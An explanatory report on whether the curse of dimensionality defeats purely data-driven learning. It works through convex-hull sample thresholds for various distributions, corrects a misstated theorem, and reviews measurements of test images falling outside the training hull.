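# Sample Complexity and Extrapolation in High Dimensions: Does the Curse of Dimensionality Defeat Purely Data-Driven Learning?

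## What is the argument from high dimension against learning from data alone?

In machine learning, a computer works out how to do a task from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules. A program that names the species in a photograph, for instance, learns from thousands of photographs that people have labelled. Designers have long disagreed about how much knowledge of the task they also need to build in. In purely data-driven learning, they build in as little as possible and rely on the examples.

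The argument from high dimension is an objection to learning from data alone. To a computer, a photograph is a list of thousands of numbers, and there are so many possible lists that no collection of examples comes close to filling the space. The examples therefore leave most answers open, and something other than data has to settle them. Researchers who agree that examples cannot come close to filling the space have still drawn opposite conclusions, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because different fields use the word "interpolation" for different things.

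### Learning from examples

A training example is an input paired with the right answer, or label, such as a photograph paired with the word "cat". The training set is the collection of these pairs. Most current systems learn from it with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the network's answers on the training set are close to the labels.

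A computer stores an input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and three fix a point in a room. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The length of the list is called the input's ambient dimension. Distance in this space is calculated as it is on a map, by squaring the difference along each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. The learner has to find a function, a rule that gives an answer at every point of the space and not only at the points in the training set.

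A distribution assigns probabilities to inputs and their labels. Among all the photographs people take, for example, cats are common and screens of random static are very rare. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, uses the standard setup, in which every training example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution and the aim is a low average error on new draws from it. This average is the generalisation error. The learner cannot compute it without access to the distribution, so it reduces its average error on the training set, on the assumption that this also reduces the generalisation error.

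More measurements do not always make a learned rule better. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) imagine sorting pictures of cars from pictures of bicycles with only five of each to learn from. One measurement per picture, such as the amount of red in it, will probably not separate the two groups with a straight line, so the designer adds more measurements until the groups separate. But nine measurements are nearly always enough to separate ten pictures perfectly, even if a coin toss decides the labels. A rule found this way can therefore classify all ten pictures correctly and still be useless on new ones, which is called overfitting.

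Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy on new inputs. Favero asks how fast the generalisation error falls as the number of examples, P, grows. Suppose the error falls in proportion to P^(-β). If β is one half, halving the error takes four times as much data. If β is one hundredth, it takes 2^100 times as much, or about 10^30. The argument from high dimension is a reason to expect β to be very small.

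### Bellman's grid

Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s to describe a problem with computer memory. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, wanted to store a function in a computer, and the usual method was to tabulate its value at every point of a regular grid. With a spacing of 0.01, a function of one variable takes 100 entries, a function of two takes 10,000, and a function of three takes a million, which was already more than the machines of the day could store. A function of five variables takes ten billion.

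Bandeira and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to sampling data. At a spacing of 0.01, 100 evenly spaced points are enough to cover a line of length one, but covering a five-dimensional cube equally finely takes 10^10, because each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by 100. For a small grey image of 784 pixels, the grid would have 10^1568 points. Even a grid that allows each pixel only two values, black or white, has about 10^236 points, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.

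Real examples do not lie on a grid, but random sampling has the same problem. According to Favero, the typical distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to P^(-1/d), where P is the number of points and d is the dimension. Halving that distance takes four times as many points in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

To avoid this difficulty, Bellman and Dreyfus replaced the table with the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the function. For five variables, a polynomial of degree five has 252 coefficients and one of degree ten has 3,003, compared with ten billion entries in the table. This works when the function is smooth enough for such a polynomial to follow it closely, and fails when the function varies arbitrarily between grid points. The polynomial needs far fewer numbers because the user knows or assumes something about the function,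 while the exponential count was for a function about which the user assumed nothing.

### Three senses of interpolation

Interpolation and extrapolation have fairly settled meanings for measurements over time. Kolmogorov and Wiener, who treated them mathematically in the 1940s, used interpolation for filling in a value between past observations and extrapolation for predicting the future. A moment between two closely spaced readings is both surrounded by data and near to data. In more than one dimension, an input can have one of these properties without the other. Machine learning also uses "interpolation" in another sense, which is unrelated to where the new input is.

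For example, three weather stations stand at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 kilometres. An input is a place on the map, given by two numbers, and the label is whether it is raining there. Two stations report dry weather and one reports rain.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. On a map, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, which here is the triangle and its interior. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as predicting for an input inside the hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation as predicting for one outside it. This report calls these hull interpolation and hull extrapolation. Predicting for a village at the centre of the triangle is hull interpolation, even though the nearest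 station is 58 kilometres away.

A point can lie outside the hull and still be close to a training example. A forecast for a village one kilometre beyond a corner of the triangle is an extrapolation by the hull definition. Yet most people would trust it more than the forecast for the centre, because there is a station only a kilometre away. Much of statistics uses the word "extrapolation" with this closeness in mind. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), for example, counts as interpolation any prediction in a region where the training data are dense enough.

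In the zero-training-error sense, interpolation is a property of the fitted rule and does not depend on where the new input lies. A rule interpolates if it reproduces the reported weather at all three stations exactly. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) defines interpolating algorithms this way, as those with zero loss on the sample. So do Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, which compares two such rules on a triangle much like this one. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the report of the closest station. Their alternative, simplicial interpolation, takes a weighted average of the three reports, with more weight for nearer corners, and here it forecasts rain wherever the average exceeds one half. Both rules match every station, but the nearest-neighbour rule forecasts rain over a third of the triangle and the averaging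 rule over a quarter, so they disagree on a twelfth of the area. Outside the triangle there is nothing to average, so Belkin and colleagues simply assign the value one half.

Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse two senses of "interpolation": predicting at a point inside the convex hull of the training data, and reaching zero training error. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) notes that in everyday usage people apply the term to any prediction at a point missing from the data, whereas approximation theorists reserve it for finding coefficients that make a formula pass through the data.

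A well-known example is loose in the same way, because whether an input lies inside or outside the training data depends on the space in which one measures. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) recounts how Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. The network handled other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. Marcus took the odd numbers to lie outside the training data, but on the number line they lie between even numbers, as 5 does between 4 and 6. If the network receives its numbers as binary digits, however, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so all the odd numbers fall outside the convex hull of the training data.

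### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand the argument takes three premises and a conclusion.

1. In a space of high dimension, no dataset that anyone could collect surrounds new inputs or covers the space closely.
2. Where the data do not reach, they do not fix the answer.
3. Real tasks are high-dimensional.

Therefore, in real tasks, data alone are not enough to fix the answers for new inputs.

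The grid supports Premise 1's claim about covering, but the claim about surrounding needs a separate argument, because a few widely spaced points, like the weather stations, can surround a large region without being close to most of it. Balestriero and colleagues argue that beyond about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of any dataset of realistic size.

The weather stations already illustrate premise 2, because two rules agreed with all the reports and differed elsewhere. The same problem arises even one metre from a dry station, since some function fits all three reports and forecasts rain there. A nearby report is informative because we assume a limit on how fast the weather can change. Suppose all three stations report a temperature of 10 degrees, and temperature never varies by more than one degree over ten kilometres. Then the temperature in the village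 one kilometre from a station must be within 0.1 degrees of 10, while in the village at the centre it could be almost 6 degrees off. The limit on the rate of change did not come from the stations. Neural networks impose few explicit limits of this kind, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* attributes their difficulty far from the training data to this, since flexible models assume almost nothing about the process that produced the data.

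Economists know a version of premise 2 that does not involve dimension. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss identification problems, which are inference problems that do not shrink as the sample grows. In the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, more than 40 per cent of respondents leave some questions about income unanswered. Doubling the number of households doubles the number of blanks and reveals none of the withheld incomes. Only a different kind of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption about the people who did not answer can fill in the blanks. The curse of dimensionality is milder in principle, because enough examples would cover the space, but the argument holds that nobody can collect that many.

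Premise 3 looks like the easiest of the three to support. Images have 784 dimensions in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 in CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. In ImageNet, a much larger collection, they have 150,528 in the form that Balestriero and colleagues used. The training sets held 50,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR and about a million for ImageNet, far fewer than the ten billion points of Bellman's grid in only five dimensions. But these are ambient dimensions. The pixels of a real photograph do not vary independently, so it may take far fewer numbers, called the intrinsic dimension, to locate a photograph among those that actually occur. Premise 3 is only as strong as the case that the intrinsic dimension, or whatever other quantity determines how much data learning requires, is also large.

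The argument also requires "reach" to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If a dataset fails to reach a new input only in that the input lies outside the hull, then premise 2 must hold for inputs outside the hull, including the village one kilometre past the corner.

### Two opposite lessons

Balestriero and colleagues accept premise 1. If new inputs in high dimension almost always lie outside the hull, then the models in use today extrapolate all the time, yet they perform very well, on some tasks better than people. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in the hull sense need not be avoided, and that whether an input lies inside or outside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will handle it. Their argument leaves open what guides a network to the right answer outside the hull. Similarly, *Into the danger zone* (2026) describes a growing literature in scientific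 computing in which trained networks predict well much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. Its own theorems cover functions that grow smoother in each successive coordinate. For these functions the region of safe extrapolation widens, which the paper calls a "blessing of high dimensionality".

Sceptics begin from the same premise and conclude that learning must depend on something besides data, which they call inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. The nearest-neighbour rule and the averaging rule used the same three reports but had different inductive biases. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that no learner can do without one. On this view, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, succeed on text, images and sound because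 their built-in preferences happen to suit the problems people care about, not because they are universal learners. Dominitz and Manski are more pessimistic, at least about missing data, and see no sign that current machine learning is on course to handle it better than people do.

Favero instead starts from the fact that networks do learn high-dimensional tasks from feasible amounts of data. This would be impossible if the tasks were arbitrary, so they must have a strong underlying structure. The question is then what that structure is and how a network comes to exploit it.

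The premises need different tests. Premise 1 depends first on how many samples it takes before a new input falls inside their hull. It also depends on whether real test images fall inside the hull of real training sets, and whether accuracy suffers when they don't, which bears on premise 2 as well. The number of samples needed to learn an arbitrary function tests premise 2 and the covering half of premise 1, because it measures how much the data leave open when the learner assumes very little. Premise 3 depends on what structure real tasks have and whether trained networks need exponentially many samples in practice. How networks behave on inputs unlike their training data is another test of premise 2. The conclusion can be judged only after these tests, and judging it includes asking what "data alone" could mean.

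## How many samples are needed before a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data?

In one dimension, a modest number of training examples surrounds almost every new input. Suppose the N training examples and the new input are numbers drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The convex hull is the interval from the smallest training example to the largest, so the new input falls outside it only if it is the smallest or largest of all N + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest and equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of falling outside is 2/(N + 1) for any continuous distribution. With 99 examples, it is 2 per cent.

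In higher dimensions, the chance that a new input falls inside the hull depends on the distribution, and few cases have a formula this simple. But a short argument gives an upper bound on that chance for every distribution.

### The emptiest half-space

A half-space is a flat boundary and everything on one side of it. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line, and in three dimensions it is a plane.

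If a new input x lies in the hull of the training inputs, then every half-space that contains x also contains a training input. Otherwise, some half-space would contain x but no training input, and all the training inputs would lie on the other side of its boundary. Their weighted averages would lie there too, and the hull consists of these averages, so x could not be in it. For example, no straight line through a village inside the triangle formed by the three weather stations can leave all three on one side.

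Now choose any half-space that contains x, and let p be the probability that the data distribution gives it. Each of the N training inputs has a chance p of landing there, so the chance that at least one does is at most N times p. Since x cannot be in the hull unless at least one does, N times p is also a ceiling on the chance that x is in the hull. This holds for every half-space containing x, and the lowest ceiling comes from the one with the smallest probability. Statisticians call that smallest probability the half-space depth of x, or Tukey depth, after John Tukey. In a formula,

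P(x is in the hull of N training inputs) ≤ N × depth(x).

*Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, 1992) used this step to study random points in a cube, and *Threshold for the measure of random polytopes* (Giannopoulos, 2023) applies it to a much wider family of distributions. The upper bound is not useful at the centre of a symmetric cloud of data, where the depth is one half. Near the edge of the cloud the depth is tiny, so x is unlikely to be inside the hull until N is around 1/depth.

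Dyer and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the number of samples needed. If x is outside the hull, one of the hull's flat faces separates it from all the training inputs. In d dimensions, d training inputs fix the position of that face. The other N − d all lie on the same side of it, and the empty side has probability at least q, the depth of x. For any particular choice of d inputs, the chance of this happening is at most 2(1 − q)^(N−d). Summing over all choices of d inputs from N gives an upper bound on the chance that x is outside the hull, which becomes negligible once N is larger than d/q times a logarithm of N. So x requires at least on the order of 1/q samples, and at most a few thousand times that in 100 dimensions.

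### Gaussian data

In the standard Gaussian distribution, each of the d coordinates is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its d squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The distance is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. In 100 dimensions, almost every point lies between 8 and 12 units from the centre.

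The distribution is the same in every direction, so the half-space containing x with the lowest probability is the one that faces directly away from the centre. Its probability is P(Z ≥ |x|), where Z is a standard normal variable and |x| is the distance of x from the centre. Setting |x| to its typical value, √d, gives these figures.

| Dimensions d | Typical distance √d | Depth P(Z ≥ √d) | 1/depth |
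|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.65 | 4.1 × 10^-3 | 245 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 7.8 × 10^-4 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 3.9 × 10^-6 | 260,000 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 2.2 × 10^-8 | 46 million |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 × 10^-24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

With a tenth of the samples in the last column, a new input at the typical distance has at most a one in ten chance of being inside the hull. A million samples, roughly the number of training images in ImageNet, equals the figure in the last column between 22 and 23 dimensions. Ten trillion samples equals it at 54. New inputs nearer the centre are easier to surround, but this makes little difference. About one in six is at least 0.7 units closer to the centre than the typical distance, and in 100 dimensions an input 9.3 units from the centre still has a depth of only 7 × 10^-21.

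The last column is a minimum, up to a factor of about two, and the true requirement is higher. For 100 dimensions, the upper bound shows that about 10^27 samples are enough for an input at the typical distance. The requirement is therefore between 10^23 and 10^27 samples, and nobody could collect even 10^23.

Balestriero and colleagues checked the low-dimensional cases by simulation. For each dimension from two to seven, they generated a Gaussian training set and one new point 500,000 times per setting and counted how often the point fell inside the hull. In two dimensions, about ten examples give even odds. In seven dimensions, their plot reaches even odds somewhere past 250 examples, which roughly agrees with the table's minimum of 245.

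An exact formula published by Kabluchko and Zaporozhets in 2020, and reprinted by Balestriero and colleagues, gives a more precise answer. The chance that a new input falls outside the hull is twice a sum of terms for k = d − 1, d − 3, d − 5 and so on. Each term is the number of ways to choose k of the N examples, multiplied by two integrals involving powers of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. In seven dimensions the sum has only four terms, and the formula gives a chance of falling inside of about one third for 250 examples and one half for about 550, which is a little over twice the minimum in the table.

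*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for large d as e^(d/2) and credits the result to Peter Pivovarov. As d increases, the chance of falling inside the hull tends to zero if the number of samples grows more slowly than this, and to one if it grows faster. At d = 100, e^(d/2) is 5 × 10^21. The table's figure is larger because 1/depth is close to e^(d/2) times √(2πd) (about 25 at d = 100), a factor that can be left out of a theorem about growth rates.

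### A misquoted theorem about the ball

Theorem 1 in Balestriero and colleagues' paper is false as printed. It states that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N samples tends to one as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is below it. At d = 100, the switch would come at about 1.1 × 10^13 samples. The paper cites a 1988 theorem for this result, but that theorem is about something else.

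In *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, Bárány and Füredi (1988) studied the chance that, among n random points from a d-dimensional ball, no point lies in the convex hull of the others. They proved that as d grows, this chance tends to one when n is 2^(d/2) divided by any fixed positive power of d, and to zero when n is 2^(d/2) multiplied by d raised to a power slightly above 3/4. So with up to about 2^(d/2) points, probably none lies in the hull of the rest, and with somewhat more, at least one probably does.

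The printed theorem therefore contradicts its own source. Take n = 2^(d/2)/√d, which is above the printed threshold. According to Bárány and Füredi, almost surely no point lies in the hull of the others, so the last point sampled lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. Under the printed theorem, that point would almost surely lie inside.

The mistake is to confuse the chance that at least one point lies inside the convex hull of the others with the chance that a particular point does. For four random points in a square, a formula by Pavel Valtr, which Balestriero and colleagues quote, gives a 25/36 chance that no point lies in the triangle formed by the other three. The chance that some point does is therefore 11/36, or about 31 per cent, but the chance that the fourth point does is a quarter of that, about 8 per cent. With n points the two chances can differ by a factor of n, and here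 n is in the trillions.

A bound due to György Elekes also shows the error. The convex hull of any N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume, wherever the points are. Bárány and Füredi (1988) restate this bound as a theorem in *Approximation of the Sphere by Polytopes Having Few Vertices*.

To prove this, let the ball have radius 1 and centre O. Each training input p defines a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from O to p, so its radius is at most one half. A point x lies in this smaller ball exactly when the lines from x to O and from x to p meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more, that is, when x·p ≥ x·x, where x·p is the dot product. Now suppose that x is in the hull but in none of the smaller balls, so that x·p < x·x for every training input p. Since x is a weighted average of the training inputs, x·x is the same weighted average of the numbers x·p.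 All of those are smaller than x·x, so their average is too, which is a contradiction. The N smaller balls therefore cover the whole hull. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d, so the smaller balls together, and therefore the hull, have at most N/2^d of the original ball's volume.

A new point drawn uniformly from the ball has a chance of at most N/2^d of falling inside the convex hull of N samples. At d = 100, the printed theorem puts the switch from almost never to almost always at N = 10^13, but the chance there is at most about 10^-17. For an even chance, N would have to be at least 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29.

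The same bound explains where Bárány and Füredi's 2^(d/2) comes from. Each of n points has a chance of at most n/2^d of lying in the hull of the others, so the chance that any of them does is at most n²/2^d, which stays small as long as n is well below 2^(d/2). Similarly, in the birthday problem, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, but it takes 253 people before one of them probably shares yours.

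Even 2^99 samples are far too few for a 100-dimensional ball. Half of the ball's volume lies beyond 0.993 of its radius. A flat cut through a point at that distance, perpendicular to the radius, removes a cap with only about 4 × 10^-96 of the volume, so the point has almost no chance of being in the hull until N is around 10^95. In d dimensions, the threshold for the ball is about d^(d/2), which Pivovarov also proved. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) lists this result alongside the thresholds for other shapes.

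Balestriero and colleagues wanted to show that the training set must grow exponentially with d to keep new points inside the hull. The correction strengthens this conclusion for the ball, where the training set must grow faster than exponentially. A version of their theorem for Gaussian data also circulates with the same threshold. That threshold is wrong too, since at d = 100 the correct figure is about 10^22, not 10^13.

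### Why the thresholds differ

Mathematicians have found the threshold for several standard distributions, and at d = 100 they are very far apart.

| Training inputs | New input | Threshold for N | Value at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corners of a cube | Anywhere in the solid cube | 1.213^d | 2 × 10^8 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | e^(d/2), or 1.649^d | 5 × 10^21 |
| Anywhere in the solid cube | Anywhere in the solid cube | 2.139^d | 10^33 |
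| Anywhere in a ball | Anywhere in the ball | about d^(d/2) | 10^100 |

These are all leading-order figures, which is why the figure for the ball is 10^100 here but 10^95 in the direct calculation. Dyer and colleagues proved both results for the cube. Their paper gives 2.136 for the solid cube, based on numerical integration, and later papers correct this value to 2.139.

The thresholds differ because typical new inputs have different depths. When the coordinates are independent, as they are in every row except the ball, the depth can be estimated one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate value x gets a penalty, the largest value over all t of tx − ln E[e^(tX)], where X is a random training coordinate and E means the average. The penalty is zero at the mean and grows towards the extremes. For a standard normal coordinate it is x²/2. Markov's inequality shows that the depth of a point is at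 most e^(-S), where S is the sum of its penalties. In high dimension S is close to cd, where c is the average penalty, so a typical point has depth about e^(-cd) and the threshold is about e^(cd).

Pafis (2023) proved in *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, the exact growth rate of the number of samples needed in d dimensions is e^(cd), where c is the average penalty per coordinate. For a bell curve the penalty is x²/2, which averages one half, so the number grows as e^(d/2). For the solid cube the average is 0.761, so the number grows as 2.14^d. For training inputs at the cube's corners and a new input anywhere in the solid cube, Dyer and colleagues found an average of ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193, so the number grows as 1.213^d.

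The 200 million examples in the first row are within reach, but that figure applies only when the training inputs are corners of the cube and the new input comes from its interior. It comes from 1.213^d, the number of random corners needed for the hull to fill most of the solid cube. If the new input is also a random corner, it is never a weighted average of other corners, so it falls inside the hull only when the training set already contains that same corner. There are 2^d corners, so at d = 100 this would take about 10^30 examples.

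The ball is the hardest case because it has no corners. In a cube, a cut that separates a typical point from the centre also takes in many corners, and so a larger share of the volume. Chakraborti and colleagues use a theorem by Helmut Groemer, which shows that for a given number of samples drawn uniformly, no convex shape of the same volume has a smaller expected hull volume than the ball. So slightly more than d^(d/2) samples suffice for every convex shape. Chakraborti and colleagues also show that symmetric convex shapes always need at least exponentially many.

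Simplexes, the higher-dimensional versions of the triangle, are closer to the cube than to the ball in the number of samples they need. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, proved that for a simplex in d dimensions this number must grow at least as fast as 1.78^d, and that 300^d is enough. They did not try to lower the 300, and they conjecture that 1.78 is the true base.

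### Heavier tails and wider training sets

All the distributions in the table are either bounded or have tails that thin out very quickly. Heavier tails lower the threshold because a few extreme examples stretch the hull far. If every coordinate follows a double-exponential distribution, with density proportional to e^(-|x|), the average penalty in Pafis's formula is about 0.335, and the threshold at d = 100 falls from 5 × 10^21 to about 3 × 10^14.

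Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, compare tails more generally, for distributions that look the same in every direction. They calculate the average number of flat faces on the hull and show that, for large N, the chance of a new point falling outside is at most that number divided by dN. The N needed to bring this chance to zero is smallest when the tails shrink like a power of the distance, larger when they shrink exponentially, and largest when the distribution stops at a boundary. They conclude that even the easiest case requires at least exponentially many samples.

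The ranking is right, but the conclusion does not follow from the proofs, which show only that the stated sample sizes are enough, not that smaller ones would fail. For Gaussian data, for example, the stated size grows faster than any exponential in d, although the true threshold is e^(d/2).

With power-law tails, the true requirement can be far smaller. A point from the multivariate t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a Gaussian point with all its coordinates multiplied by one random factor, which is usually near one and occasionally much larger. In 100 dimensions, half of all points lie within about 11.3 units of the centre. The depth at that distance is about 7.5 × 10^-4, compared with roughly 10^-23 for a Gaussian point at its own typical distance. With the t-distribution's depth, Dyer and colleagues' second result, which holds for any distribution that assigns zero probability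 to every hyperplane, implies that 1.5 million examples are enough for their convex hull to contain half of all new inputs. About 200 million examples are enough for 99 per cent, whereas Zhao and colleagues' sufficient condition for the same distribution requires more than 10^64.

The number of samples here grows only like a power of d. High dimension alone therefore does not put new inputs outside the hull, and premise 1 of the argument also requires thin-tailed data. Bonnet and colleagues found similar behavior for a closely related family of distributions. When the number of degrees of freedom, k, grows faster than ln d but slower than d, their threshold is about (d/k)^(k/2), which is much less than exponential in d.

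The other assumption behind the large numbers is that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose that both are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, but the training inputs are spread twice as widely in every direction. A typical new input is then only five training standard deviations from the mean, and 1/depth falls from 10^23 to 3.5 million. When the training data are spread far more than √d times as widely as the new inputs, Bonnet and colleagues show that 3d ln d samples are enough, which is about 1,400 for d = 100. Someone who can choose the training inputs can therefore surround future inputs with relatively few samples by sampling well beyond the range where those inputs will occur. But the training examples are then typically very far from the inputs they surround, so this doesn't help to cover the space closely.

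### Which dimension counts

So far d has been the number of coordinates in which the data vary. In real data, the ambient and intrinsic dimensions can differ greatly. Balestriero and colleagues ran two further simulations to find out which one determines how many samples are needed. In one, they placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in spaces of increasing dimension, and the number of samples needed for a given chance of a new point falling inside the hull did not change. It cannot change, because adding unused coordinates does not affect whether one point is a weighted average of the others.

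In the other simulation, the data lay along a winding one-dimensional curve that extended into every dimension of the space. The number of samples needed rose as the dimension of the space increased from two to seven, even though the curve remained one-dimensional. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this number grows exponentially with the hull dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, and that the ambient and intrinsic dimensions do not matter.

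A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that new points fall inside the convex hull of the samples. A circle is one-dimensional and has a hull dimension of two, yet no point on it is a weighted average of other points on it, so a new point falls outside the hull however many samples there are. The hull dimension does not fix the number of samples needed either. A closed path in 100 dimensions, made of 101 straight edges that run from corner to corner of a simplex, has a hull dimension of 100. A new point on one edge is inside the hull as soon as there are samples on both sides of it along that edge, and about 400 samples give an even chance of this. The hull dimension determines how many samples are needed only when the data fill the flat subspace that contains them in a known way, such as with a Gaussian distribution.

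The size of the variation in each direction does not affect whether a new input falls inside the hull, because stretching or squashing the space along any direction preserves weighted averages. Suppose that Gaussian data vary by about one unit in each of 10 directions and by a thousandth of a unit in each of 90 others. A new input is exactly as likely to fall inside the hull as it would be if the data varied equally in all 100 directions. Ignoring the 90 directions with tiny variation reduces 1/depth from 10^23 to 1,300, although it moves each point by only about a hundredth of a unit. A new input can thus count as an extrapolation because of variations too small to notice.

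Projecting data linearly onto fewer dimensions can move a new input into the convex hull of the training data but never out of it, because a linear projection preserves weighted averages. Two-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional data therefore make new inputs look better surrounded than they are. Balestriero and colleagues illustrated this with the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. They drew the corners in two dimensions using eight popular methods, most of them nonlinear, and in every picture many corners appeared to be surrounded.

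A projection that roughly preserves the distances between points does not remove enough dimensions to make a new input likely to fall inside the hull. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection exists, but the number of dimensions it keeps grows with ln N, where N is the number of points. For a million points, the version that Balestriero and colleagues quote keeps more than 600 dimensions, even if distances may change by up to half. For Gaussian data, the hull of a million points stops being likely to contain a new point at around 23 dimensions.

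## Do real test inputs fall inside the convex hull, and does it matter for accuracy?

For Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, no feasible training set is large enough for its convex hull to contain a new input. But photographs are not Gaussian. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and when data has heavier tails, the hull can contain new inputs with far fewer examples. Answering the question for photographs therefore requires checking real test images against the convex hull of real training images.

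### Pixels and network features

Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet fall inside the convex hull as the number of values kept per image increases. They either enlarged a patch taken from the centre of each image or blurred the image and sampled it on an increasingly fine grid. Both methods went up to 147 values, which is 19 per cent of an MNIST image but only about a thousandth of an ImageNet one. The share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as values were added, and became negligible long before they amounted to a whole image.

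If a small patch of a test image, such as its centre, lies outside the convex hull of the same patches from the training images, then the whole image lies outside the hull of the training images. Cropping an image to a patch is a linear projection, so it can't move an image from inside the hull to outside it. The same is true of blurring an image and keeping a grid of its pixels.

The share fell at a different rate for each collection. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to differences in hull dimension, which they estimated by counting the directions that account for 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in the patches. But this count leaves out directions with little variation, which affect hull membership as much as those with more, so it is not the hull dimension. The count may correlate with the rate of decline without explaining it.

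Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers, called features, and the last layer chooses a label from the final list rather than from the raw pixels. Test images may therefore fall inside the hull when described by these features, even if they fall outside it when described by pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that describes each image by 512 features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted the test images inside the hull. They did the same for an untrained copy of the network and for 512 random mixtures of the pixels.

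| Images | Source of the numbers | Inside hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random mixtures of pixels | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Untrained ResNet18 | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random mixtures of pixels | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Untrained ResNet18 | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
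| ImageNet | Random mixtures of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Untrained ResNet18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

On ImageNet, the dataset the network was trained on, the share of test inputs inside the hull falls from 90 to 26 to 1 per cent as more of the network's features are included. With all 512 features it could only be lower. Much of this fall comes from the number of dimensions alone. If the features were Gaussian, at most about a quarter of new inputs could lie inside the hull of a million training points in 30 dimensions.

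Training ResNet18 barely changed the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull, even though the trained network recognises most ImageNet photographs and the untrained one does no better than guessing.

### Why a low intrinsic dimension does not help

Photographs may have a low intrinsic dimension, but that would not guarantee that new ones fall inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues' simulated one-dimensional curve is a counterexample.

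To be inside the convex hull, a new input must be a weighted average of training inputs, with the same weights reproducing all of its coordinates. Each independent direction in which the data vary adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. The hull dimension is the number of these directions, so the number of equations depends on the hull dimension and not on the intrinsic dimension.

For example, a film might show a single white dot crossing a black screen of 784 pixels, one pixel at a time. One number, the dot's position, identifies each frame. But the average of two frames shows two grey dots, and no weighted average of other frames shows one white dot in a new place. A test frame is therefore inside the convex hull of the training set only if the training set already contains it. The film has an intrinsic dimension of one, but the convex hull of its frames has dimension 783.

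Now suppose the dot fades out at one pixel while it fades in at the next. The half-faded frames are averages of the frames on either side, so the convex hull of a modest number of training frames contains most new ones. The hull's dimension is still 783, which sets the number of equations, but how hard they are to satisfy also depends on whether the data move in straight lines. Photographs probably behave more like the first film, because a moving object carries sharp edges across the pixels.

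### How far outside the hull test images lie

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the training images. For each test image, there is a flat boundary with that image on one side and every training image on the other. The same was true when the images were represented by wavelets or by the features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, even in a late layer with only 64 features.

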